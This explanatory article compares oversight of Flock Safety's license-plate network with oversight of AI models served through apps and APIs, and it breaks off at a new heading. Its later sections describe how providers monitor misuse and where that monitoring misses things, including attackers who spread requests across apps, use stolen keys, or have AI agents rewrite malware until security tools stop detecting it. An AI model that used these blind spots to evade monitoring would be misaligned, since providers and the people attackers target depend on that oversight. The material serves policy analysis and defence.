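# Access sprawl when one powerful AI system or database serves thousands of operators

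## How one system comes to serve thousands of operators

Access sprawl is growth in the number of organisations, people and programs that can use one system, beyond what any single party can track. It affects large databases, such as those American police use to look up vehicles, and artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies rent out over the internet. One organisation builds and runs the system, thousands of others buy access, and each buyer decides which of its staff or customers may use it. The organisation running the system may have a complete list of accounts and still not know why someone made a particular search. Each buyer knows its own users but very little about other buyers' users.

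The provider is the organisation that runs the shared system. An operator is an independent organisation, such as a police department or a company that builds an app on top of a model, that gets access from the provider and passes it on to its own users. The end user is whoever makes the individual search or request, usually a person but sometimes an automated script.

Someone has to notice when an end user misuses the system, and people disagree about who. Some would leave the job to each operator, some want the provider to watch everyone, and others put more trust in limits set before use and checks by outsiders. Judging between these views requires knowing how access passes from one party to the next and what each party can see.

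### A license-plate network

A license-plate reader is a camera that records each passing plate, with the place and time, in a database that police can search. The first one dates from 1976, according to The Marshall Project's criminal-justice newsletter *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*, but the devices became common police tools only in the last twenty years or so. The most prominent American vendor is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017.

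By Flock's own count in August 2026, its network had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, 140,000 active users and 20 billion plate scans a month, or roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day, according to The Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, which carried a Washington Post investigation. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), from a site that campaigns against the network, supports the camera count, having found 123,638 cameras in service in an outside researcher's dataset. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search the data. Homeowners' associations and strip malls also buy cameras, but they can search only their own.

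Each customer's cameras form a small network with its own administrator, and the customer owns the data. Agency leaders decide which officers get a login. An officer with a login enters a plate number and a reason and gets back the sightings, without needing a warrant. The officer can also search by description, such as any white minivan with bumper stickers.

Each operator decides how many people hold logins. After his office uncovered misuse, Sheriff Gerald Couch of Hall County, Georgia, said in September 2026 that he would cut the number of people with Flock access from 124 to 24 (Silva, 2026, *What to know about Flock Safety*).

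Sharing is a separate decision. An agency can keep its cameras to itself or open them to one other department, every agency within a set distance, or its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, a pool whose members can search one another's cameras across the country for a single complete plate number. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) lists these options and describes each as a local choice. The company has since added a filter by offence. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes that a city could let its neighbours search for stolen cars and violent suspects while blocking searches for immigration enforcement.

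Others dispute how much control the settings give. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR, 2025) examined records from 31 agencies in Washington State and concluded that the US Border Patrol had apparently accessed the plate data of at least ten local agencies that had not explicitly authorised it. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) pointed out that Flock's default agreement with police departments also gives the company a licence to share their plate data.

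Every search leaves an entry in an audit log showing who searched, when, what they searched for and the reason they gave. Flock keeps these entries permanently and copies each one to the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. The officer's supervisors can therefore see the search, and so can a department a thousand miles away, although that department cannot tell from the entry whether the search was for a real case. Flock's software can scan the searches of every agency that has switched the scanning on. Drivers cannot see the entries unless an agency releases its logs. The default retention period for the plate sightings themselves was 30 days until August 2026, when Flock cut it to seven and let existing customers keep the period they had.

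Copying a record of every search to every agency whose data it covers produces very large logs. Jason Hunyar, a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, obtained records showing that his city's camera data had been included in more than 17 million searches, WSB-TV reported. Houston police ran 961,395 of them. Eighty-seven agencies had searched Dunwoody's data more often than Dunwoody's own officers, who therefore cannot have made much more than one per cent of the searches. The local police said the outside agencies were running nationwide searches for particular plates, so most of those officers probably weren't thinking of Dunwoody.

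### The chain behind a request to an AI model

Access to an AI model often passes through more than one company. For example, when a tenant uses an app to draft a letter to a landlord, the app company's server adds its own instructions to the tenant's request and sends the whole text through an API, the interface an operator's software uses to send requests to the provider's system. The API may belong to the company that made the model or to a cloud platform, which hosts models from several makers and bills the app company for use. The model generates a letter, which travels back the same way.

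*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, describes the split between these parties as a lasting feature of how companies deploy models. The developer that trains a model is usually not the party that serves it to customers, and the user is separate from both. Ansari adds a fourth role for those who modify a model or build tools around it.

The parties see different things:

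- The tenant sees the app and the letter, and may not know which model wrote it.
- The app company sees the tenant's account, the text in both directions and whatever it asked for at sign-up, which may be no more than an email address.
- The cloud platform sees a paying customer and the secret key that the customer's software presents with each request. The text passes through its machines, but contracts and settings determine whether it keeps or reads any of it.
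- The model company, if it serves the model itself, receives the text and the app company's key. It can tell one tenant from another only if the app company sends some identifier along. If a cloud platform hosts the model, the model company may learn little beyond how much use there was.

Several arrangements further limit what the provider can see. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store an operator's requests or the model's answers. Resellers, which sell access through accounts they control, hide the real user from the provider. Some developers also publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computer, where no provider can see how it is used. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap that controls at commercial providers cannot cover.

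### Four steps of access control

Controlling access takes four steps. Someone identifies the user, someone decides what that user is authorised to do, software records what the user did, and someone later reviews the record. In both examples, different parties carry out different steps.

| Step | License-plate network | AI model reached through an app |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The agency gives each officer a personal login; Flock requires a second proof of identity at sign-in | The app company signs up its users; the provider identifies the app company by its account and key |
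| Authorise | The agency decides who may search, and which outside agencies may search its cameras | The app company decides what its users may do, within usage rules that the provider sets for everyone |
| Record | Flock's software logs each search and copies the entry to every agency searched | Each party keeps its own log, or none |
| Review | Supervisors at the agency check their officers' searches; other agencies can inspect searches of their cameras | The app company can check its own users; the provider can look across operators, as far as it sees or keeps the requests |

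The biggest difference is in the first row. Flock Safety's *Controlled Access for Everyone* rules out shared logins, so each log entry should be traceable to one officer. An AI provider more often traces a record to a company, and must then ask that company which customer was responsible. Identity verification, called "know your customer" after the banking rule, means checking who a customer is before granting access. Ansari points out that proposals to apply it to AI developed around model training, where customers are few, large and committed to long computing jobs. Requests to a finished model are small and very numerous, and programs generate many of them.

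Verifying a person's identity does not establish what that person is allowed to do. An IT employee at the University of Georgia Police Department had administrative access to Flock but no authority to run his own investigations. He ran 85 unauthorised searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). His login was genuine, but the software allowed him to do more than his job did, and only the department was in a position to know that.

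Review can also fail when the person responsible for checking the log is the one misusing the system. The Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) noted that in some towns the police chief is also the Flock administrator. Some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse, including for stalking former partners.

Flock has begun to automate part of the reviewing. Its Audit Assistance tool, which all police customers must adopt by the end of 2026, uses anomaly detection to flag activity that departs from the normal pattern of a user or organisation. An administrator at the agency then has to decide whether each flag points to misuse or is a false positive (legitimate use flagged by mistake).

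### How the numbers grow

If each of the 6,000 communities in Flock's count is one agency, the 140,000 active users average about 23 per agency. A police supervisor could plausibly know 23 people and what they are working on.

The sharing links are another matter. Let one link mean that one agency may search another's cameras. Houston searching Dunwoody is one link and Dunwoody searching Houston is a second, because each agency decides about its own data. If every agency can share with every other, each of the 6,000 has 5,999 possible partners, and the number of possible one-way links is

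6,000 × 5,999 = 35,994,000,

or about 36 million. One more agency adds about 23 users and 12,000 possible links. The number of users rises in step with the number of agencies, while the number of links rises roughly with its square.

The agency count is uncertain. Flock told the Post that it had 7,000 law enforcement agencies in 6,000 communities, since one community can have both a police department and a sheriff. With 7,000 agencies instead of 6,000, the average falls to 20 users per agency and the number of possible links rises by over a third, to about 49 million.

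The real number must be well below these upper bounds, because agencies can decline to share, or share only with neighbours. Flock Safety told California agencies in an update that they can no longer set up sharing with out-of-state or federal agencies, even by mistake, which removes a large block of links. In an opinion piece in the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), the ACLU of Georgia wrote that Atlanta's police share with nearly 2,000 other departments. If all 6,000 agencies shared as widely as Atlanta, there would be about 12 million links. Many small departments probably share less, but Dunwoody had joined a nationwide network that Hunyar put at over 6,000 outside agencies.

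An administrator who joins the national pool changes one setting, which opens the agency's cameras to thousands of other agencies without a separate decision about each. The count of 12 million also leaves out informal access. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over misuse that, according to Rankin and Lauer, included letting an officer from an outside agency use the city's cameras. The log lists such a search under a Savannah employee's name.

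The provider's staff does not grow with the square of the number of operators. Flock had 1,409 employees before it cut 391 jobs in December 2026, ABC News reported. That leaves about one employee, counting all roles, for every 140 active users.

Access to an AI model spreads differently, mainly through each operator's customers. Two apps built on the same model have no reason to share their users' requests with each other, so there are few links between operators. But a provider with 1,000 operators, each serving 1,000 customers, has a million end users two steps away, and if those customers are businesses with 1,000 users each, the figure is a billion. Each operator sees only the activity that passes through its own app, so someone who spreads misuse over several apps will look like a light user in all of them.

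### Where a database and a model differ

The comparison between the two systems has a limit. A search of a license-plate database reveals stored facts about someone, such as when their car passed a particular camera. Nearly every search is the same act, and only its purpose makes it proper or improper. An agency can therefore state in advance that officers may search only for police work, and the provider can turn acceptable purposes into a menu. Since December 2025, officers in California have had to choose an offence type from a fixed list. Some cases are harder, such as one The Marshall Project describes, in which a San Francisco officer came under investigation for using Flock to look for his wife's stolen car. The theft was a real crime, but he had a conflict of interest in searching for the car himself. An agency can settle cases like that with a sentence in its policy.

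A model does open-ended work and has no such menu. A request for code that tests a network for weak passwords may come from the company that owns the network or from an intruder, and a provider that blocks the intruder's request also blocks the company's. Sometimes no single request is improper. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can consist of thousands of ordinary questions that break the rules only because the provider forbids that use of the answers. An operator with a narrow product can recognize an out-of-place request more easily than the provider can. The maker of the tenants' letter app knows its users should be writing letters to landlords, and can treat a request for network-scanning code as odd whatever the reason behind it.

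In the log of a license plate search, an officer tracking a former girlfriend leaves much the same entry as a detective tracking a robber. A request to an AI model contains the task itself, so anyone entitled to read it has far more evidence of whether the use was proper. The request also reveals far more about the person who wrote it, so Ansari expects privacy law to constrain the monitoring of individual requests more tightly than the monitoring of training runs.

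## The case for leaving oversight to each operator

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, has argued for local oversight. "No one elected me the police chief of America," he told Forbes in 2025, The Inquirer reported, adding that he didn't think it was Flock's job to "police the police." That December he told CNN (2025) that his job was to build the tools and supply guardrails for cities to put in place. On this view, the provider owes its customers a working system and a reliable record of how people use it. Each customer decides who may search and for what, and deals with anyone who breaks the rules.

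### Why the operator may be the best judge

Operators have information that the logs don't contain. In Menasha, Wisconsin, a police officer labelled his searches for his then-girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint described by The Inquirer. (He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.) That label would look ordinary to a reviewer at Flock's offices in Atlanta, but a sergeant in Menasha could find out in a few minutes whether anyone had asked for such a check. Langley announced in August 2026 that every police search would need a case code by the end of the year, except in emergencies, but a reviewer who cannot open the case file would learn little from the code.

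An employer can also impose stronger sanctions than a vendor. Flock can suspend a login, while a police department can order an officer to explain a search, put him on leave or fire him. Many departments treat personal use of a police database as a firing offence, according to Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, cited in The Inquirer.

Another argument for local oversight is that voters can remove the city officials who set the rules, but have no such power over the head of a vendor like Flock. Cities disagree about immigration enforcement, for example, and a vendor that judged every search centrally would have to impose one answer on all of them. In The Drive's *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Langley argued for local control over how long to keep plate sightings. By his figures, cutting the period from 30 days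 to 14 would mean 30 per cent fewer crimes solved with the system. He said the mayor and city council should decide whether to accept that trade.

The democratic argument works best for a department that searches only its own cameras. Houston's police answer to Houston's voters, yet they ran nearly a million of the searches that included Dunwoody's cameras. A Dunwoody driver who objects can press Dunwoody to stop sharing its data, but has no say in how Houston supervises its officers.

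Operators also have confidential information to protect. To judge whether searches are justified, a provider would need to know about the investigations behind them, including investigations of the police themselves. A law firm that uses an AI model to sort a client's papers has a similar reason to keep the model company's staff from reading them. Flock has moved its contracts in this direction. Its chief legal officer announced in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) that the company had removed a clause allowing it to disclose a customer's confidential information when a government agency requested it to avert imminent harm to someone, so the customer now makes that decision.

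Langley sometimes also suggests that Flock could not monitor its customers anyway. He told The Drive that the company is only the "custodian" of its customers' data and has no access to it. Flock's own documents suggest otherwise. Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) let the company access footage if it believed in good faith that it needed to in order to enforce the agreement or deal with security, privacy or fraud problems. When press reports questioned Flock's dealings with federal agencies, Langley wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that the company had reviewed the same audit logs that its customers use. Stanley also found that the February 2026 terms left customers as owners of the data but let Flock alone decide how, when and in what form they could access it. Flock can evidently see a good deal when it chooses to, so the case for local oversight has to rest on the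 operator's better knowledge and stronger claim to decide.

### How a provider hands the job over

Delegation begins with a contract that limits what the system may be used for. Flock's 2025 terms allowed any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose," which covers both a murder inquiry and a shop's losses from theft. The Inquirer reported that police departments agree in their contracts to use the system only for "bona fide investigations" of crime. The August 2026 terms expressly forbid using it to harass or stalk anyone, according to Haley. Those terms don't apply to agencies that signed fixed agreements, which keep their original wording.

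The agency then hands out the logins. The 2025 terms limited them to the customer's own officers, employees and agents, and required an email address issued by the customer. Under the same terms, "Customer shall be responsible for all acts and omissions of Authorized End Users."

Flock supplies the audit log and a set of controls, many of them optional for the agency. Flock Safety's *Accountability Built Into The System* lists filters that block searches made for purposes an agency's policy prohibits, and web portals where an agency can publish its rules and usage. Langley wrote that more than 1,500 agencies had published a portal by August 2026. That is roughly a fifth of the 7,000 law enforcement agencies that Flock counts.

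The agency is responsible for reviewing the searches and punishing misuse. If someone finds a violation, Flock Safety states, "the agency enforces its own disciplinary rules." Flock can still suspend individual users or whole customers. Haley writes that it now needs only a reasonable suspicion of misuse to do so, whereas the earlier terms required it to establish a violation first.

Flock is also introducing automatic lockouts for users whose searches look abnormal, and the agency's administrator then reviews each lockout. Langley conceded in Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate* that communities had "a higher expectation of Flock" than he may have had himself. The company has moved some way from its 2025 position, but Security Management, a trade magazine, pointed out that many of the August changes will work only if customers enforce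 them.

### The FBI's older model

American police shared a national database long before Flock existed. The National Crime Information Center (NCIC), which the FBI opened in 1967, holds records on stolen cars, wanted people and the like, and an officer can check it during a traffic stop. According to the FBI's archived web page *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)*, the bureau has managed the system jointly with federal, state, local and tribal agencies from the beginning. Here too the local department supervises its own officers, but public officials outside the department check whether it does.

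The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) sets minimum rules for everyone with access to the bureau's criminal justice data, including contractors, and requires logging use and reviewing the logs. A local agency may adopt stricter rules but not looser ones. A state-level body called a CJIS Systems Agency oversees the departments that connect through it, and each department names a coordinator to deal with that body.

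California is an example of how a rule passes down this chain. The FBI issued a new version of its policy on June 26, 2026. Four weeks later, the California Department of Justice sent *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) to every agency on the state's police telecommunications network, summarizing the changes and reminding each agency that it must review its own compliance every year.

Outsiders then check the self-review. Mondaq's *FBI Has Updated the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* describes a formal audit every three years in addition to the annual one. Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice prepared for tribal agencies say the audit is meant to keep the data reliable and make sure the agency follows the rules. The department's *National Crime Information Center (NCIC) Questionnaire* asks whether the agency screens people before giving them unescorted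 access to the data, and whether a written agreement covers any searches it runs for other agencies. That last question would have been useful in Savannah, where police employees let an outside officer use the city's cameras.

Auditing police agencies is a manageable amount of work for a state. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, or about 360 per state. Auditing each of them every three years would mean 120 audits a year in an average state, about one every two working days. Flock has no comparable state-level auditors to check its 7,000 agencies.

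But an audit of procedures is a shallow check. A department can have a screening policy and signed agreements while one of its officers looks up his neighbours, and nearly three years may pass before an auditor returns. Chiefs may also take little notice of the findings. Police Chief Magazine's *CJIS Security Policy Modernization* asked how many American police leaders were closely familiar with the results of their last FBI or state audit, and its tone suggested that few were.

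Local control can also leave mistakes uncorrected. Joel Feder, the motoring journalist who interviewed Langley for The Drive, was driving a borrowed Range Rover when police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped him on suspicion of stealing it. Los Angeles police had left the digits 10 out of a plate number they entered in NCIC, and Flock's cameras matched the shortened number to Feder's car. The Plymouth officers worked out what had happened, but told him that only the unit that had made the entry could correct it. Flock lets a department suppress a bad alert only for itself because, as Langley told Feder, "local decisions should stay local." If Plymouth had suppressed this one, neighbouring Minneapolis would still have received it.

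### Contracts for AI models

AI companies put similar duties on the businesses that build on their models. OpenAI's 2025 business terms made each customer responsible for everything that happened under its account, including what its own users did. Anthropic bound both its commercial customers and their users to its usage policy. Under the September 2025 version of that policy, an operator whose app gave individuals advice in fields such as law and health care had to have a qualified professional check the advice before it went out, and had to disclose that AI was involved.

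Both companies' software interfaces also had a field where an operator could identify the end user behind each request. OpenAI recommended sending a scrambled version of the username or email address, and Anthropic asked operators to leave out names and contact details. If the tenants' letter app fills in the field this way, the provider can see that the same customer sent 40 suspicious requests. It can then block that identifier alone or ask the app company to deal with the customer. Only the app company can connect the identifier to a person. An honest operator has a reason to fill in the field, because otherwise the provider may have to suspend the whole app to stop one user.

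The case for delegation carries over to AI better for some operators than for others. Like a police department, a bank that gives a model to its own employees knows what their jobs are and can dismiss them. The operator of an app that lets anyone sign up with an email address knows almost nothing about its users, and the most it can do is close an account, which the user can replace in minutes. Its customers are also poorly suited to hold it to account, since those who misuse the app would prefer that nobody looked.

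### When the reviewer is the misuser

Delegation fails most plainly when the person responsible for catching misuse commits it. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, who faced charges of stalking and misusing license-plate readers, ran the department that should have been checking his searches. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock. According to the criminal complaint, the detective had used Flock to watch someone himself and later admitted putting a GPS tracker on the victim's car.

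Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) calls the system's logs tamper-proof and argues that they have often helped investigators identify the officer and support a prosecution. It adds that bad officers would behave just as badly without the technology and would be less likely to get caught. The argument has some merit, because a chief who controls his department's logins still can't erase his searches, and every other agency whose cameras he searched has a copy. The Washington Post's analysis of police and court records, which The Inquirer carried, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused over misuse of license-plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases.

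That reply explains how an outside investigator can prove a case, but not what would prompt one to open the log. Sometimes the misuser gave himself away. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, messaged his ex-wife demanding to know where she had taken their children, and the Braselton chief texted his former girlfriend that he had looked her up on Flock. A stalker who kept quiet would have given his victim much less reason to complain. The FBI's arrangement is better in this respect because its auditors come whether or not anyone has complained. But its audits are three years apart, and the Braselton chief's searches, which ran for about 13 months, could easily fall between two of them.

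Even a complete log doesn't establish why someone ran a search. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff at the time used a license-plate reader system to search for his wife's car several times a day for weeks. He said he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that his office couldn't prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and noted that Idaho has no separate offence of misusing a license-plate reader. The sheriff resigned months later without facing charges.

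The same reply is weaker for AI models. It depends on a record that the misuser cannot reach, such as the copies held by other police agencies. With an AI model, the misuser may be the operator itself, for instance a company that sets up an app as cover for its own requests. The operator's log may be the only record, particularly under zero data retention, and the operator can delete it.

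## The case for monitoring by the provider

A provider that checks requests as they arrive doesn't depend on a log that the operator can delete. Requests to its own API pass through its machines whichever app they come from, so if someone spreads an attack over several apps, the provider has a chance of noticing that the requests all concern the same victim.

Central monitoring also applies one standard to every operator. Operators vary in how much care they take, and a user turned away by a strict one can sign up with a lax one. If both run on the same model, the provider's rules apply at both. The provider can also use what it learns from one customer to monitor the rest. When a police department works out how an officer disguised his searches, the next department may have to discover the method for itself, but an AI company can add it to its detection software and check every customer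 for it.

Finally, the provider can cut off access without waiting for anyone else to act. An app company can close a user's account only on its own app. The provider can also block that user's requests from other apps, if it can recognise them, and it can shut off a whole app if the app company is the problem.

The same arguments apply to police databases, especially in towns where the chief is also the Flock administrator. However, Flock's staff would have less information to judge by than an AI company's staff.

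### From a flagged request to a ban

AI companies publish only part of how they monitor for misuse, but the large ones use broadly similar methods. They start with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text is to fall into a forbidden category such as malware. A very high score can stop a request before the model answers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes this kind of blocking on Anthropic's most capable models, for work such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic also uses probes, which typically look for warning signs in the model's internal computations instead of in the text.

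Many suspicious requests score in the middle, and a single one proves little, since a script that tests passwords has honest uses. The provider therefore groups the scores by account, which makes it easier to notice someone who asks for 40 such scripts in an evening, each aimed at a different company's server. If an app company sends all its customers' requests under one key, this grouping lumps the customers together unless the company fills in the end-user field.

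Analysts then investigate the accounts that stand out, reading flagged exchanges and looking for evidence outside the company. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it loses sight of an influence operation once the material is published, so its investigators turn to public reporting and data from other platforms.

If the analysts conclude that an account broke the rules, the company bans it, along with any others they can link to the same people. OpenAI also blocked new registrations when dealing with a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Banned users may appeal, but a mistaken ban can take a business's product offline, if it runs on the model, until the company reviews the appeal.

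The last step is to share what the investigation found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier to detect such activity, and sent technical indicators to partners. An indicator might be the address of a server the attacker used, which another company can look for in its own logs. Google lists classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans among its measures for Gemini. SecurityBrief reported that Google also uses what it learns from such cases in its safety systems.

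### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

A classifier finds the kinds of misuse that its makers thought of. To find other kinds, someone needs an overview of how people use the model, but no staff could read millions of conversations to get one, and customers wouldn't want them to.

In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that produces such an overview. An AI model first writes a short note on each conversation that records the topic but leaves out names and other private details. Software then groups notes with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups that come from too few users, and another automated check removes descriptions that might still identify someone. Analysts browse what remains, starting with broad themes and opening the narrower ones inside them.

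Clio found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag. The company removed the accounts.

A summary is of little use against misuse unless someone can find the accounts behind it. Anthropic therefore made an exception to the privacy protection and let a small number of authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts for safety investigations. The rule that drops small groups protects people with unusual requests, but it also protects a lone attacker with an unusual project.

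Anthropic followed Clio in 2025 with hierarchical summarisation, which it built to monitor a model that can operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. One click on an advertisement is harmless, but a summary of thousands of sessions can show that somebody is running a click farm. Investigators have since used summaries too. For their 2026 study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues extracted the attack techniques from a summary of each account's activity.

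### What the companies have found

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has chapters on cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

The cyber cases range from state espionage to attacks by lone activists. One Russian-speaking group, which attacked mainly Ukrainian and other European targets, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until they no longer detected it. Another group, working in Chinese and probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic's investigators identified two of its members as undergraduates. Most of the methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment. In Anthropic's view, however, attacks now needed less skilled labour,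 and some attackers completed a breach in two or three hours.

In one of the nine influence operations, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages and took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. LKM was a business customer, so a system that left oversight to operators would have relied on LKM to report its own activity.

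The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes cases from other chapters. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Five other cases involved working scientists in biology, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm.

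That report covers the cases Anthropic found most notable, and the company warns that they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

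Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the most common use was writing malware, which 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) did. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used the model for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the person or group, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. They added the parts because multiplying them would give zero to anyone who scored zero on one part, such as a person who had built working malware but had no known victim. As a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent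 in the second.

The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. A detector that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the group among much less dangerous users. The attack was unusual because the group had built software that let the AI agent carry out one stage after another with little human help. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of multi-step activity.

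OpenAI's recent reports deal mostly with propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and complained online that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. Neither campaign seems to have drawn much genuine response, and OpenAI put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads.

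OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation's members used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the think tank published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI therefore saw much of the operation's internal paperwork but less of its propaganda.

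The latest report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out in November and covers misuse of Gemini and of other organisations' tools. Its main finding is that Russian-speaking hackers used a system called exploit_agent to run what Google considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The tools were fast but left obvious traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google can't read the logs of other companies' models, so some of its evidence must come from sources such as investigations of break-ins.

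### How much goes undetected

All of these are cases that a company caught and then chose to publish. They prove that providers can detect serious misuse, including misuse by their own business customers. They don't reveal what share of it the providers catch, which is

share caught = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed).

The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, and the published figures don't show how many similar accounts escaped notice. If another 100 did, the company caught 89 per cent of the total, but if another 8,000 did, it caught 9 per cent.

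The rise in risk scores is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. The score also depends partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so an improved classifier could raise the scores even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. And the study included only accounts whose activity the company knew in enough detail to classify.

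Anthropic reports that only one of its September cases, a distillation case, involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The extra safeguards on those models may have worked, or some of the people who misused them may have been better at hiding it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concluded that monitoring can prevent some undesired behaviour but has "substantial limitations," and that there are important gaps in the evidence about how well safeguards work in the real world.

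Some of Anthropic's published successes began with information from outside the company. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner. In an earlier case, North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs, and Anthropic found many of the accounts through press coverage and information from partners.

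Tips like these could help measure detection. If a company published how many of the reported cases its own software had already flagged, say 30 out of 40, outsiders could roughly estimate the share of misuse it catches. The estimate would be too high if outsiders mostly notice careless misusers, who are also easier for classifiers to find.

A provider can cut off access at once when it knows whom to cut off, but finding out can take weeks. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and an activist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. Breaches can take as little as two hours, so a ban after three weeks mainly protects later victims.

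### One company as judge

Central monitoring makes one company the judge of thousands of lawful businesses. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were being asked to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight, which he called an uncomfortable position for them (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

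The biology cases illustrate his point. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants planned to do the research at a military institute, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether they meant to make a weapon. Governments have biosafety committees and export controls for questions like this, but in this case a company decided based on what its customer had typed.

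A provider can also have a stake in the cases it investigates. OpenAI needs data centres, and one of the campaigns it exposed in June 2026 opposed them. OpenAI said it objected because the users had hidden who they were, and it acknowledged that the campaign had seized on concerns Americans really had. Such concealment is a reasonable ground for a ban, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence and outsiders can't easily check it.

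Defenders of central monitoring reply that the provider can't avoid judging how its model is used. It already decides what the model will refuse to do, and ignoring an attack it could see on its own machines would also be a choice. The people at risk are often strangers to the operator, such as patients whose hospital records an attacker is stealing, and the operator's customers have little reason to speak up for them.

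Providers can also ban only a narrow set of uses, such as writing ransomware, that few lawful businesses need. For work that both attackers and defenders do, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program through which security professionals can keep using its models. The programme helps security firms that apply and are accepted, but it does less for a small company that has never heard of it and finds its network test blocked.

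The reply is strongest for grave harms that look much the same in any setting. It is weak for everyday questions, such as whether a bank employee had a good reason to look up a particular client, because the employer knows more and the provider would mostly be guessing.

### Use that the provider can't see

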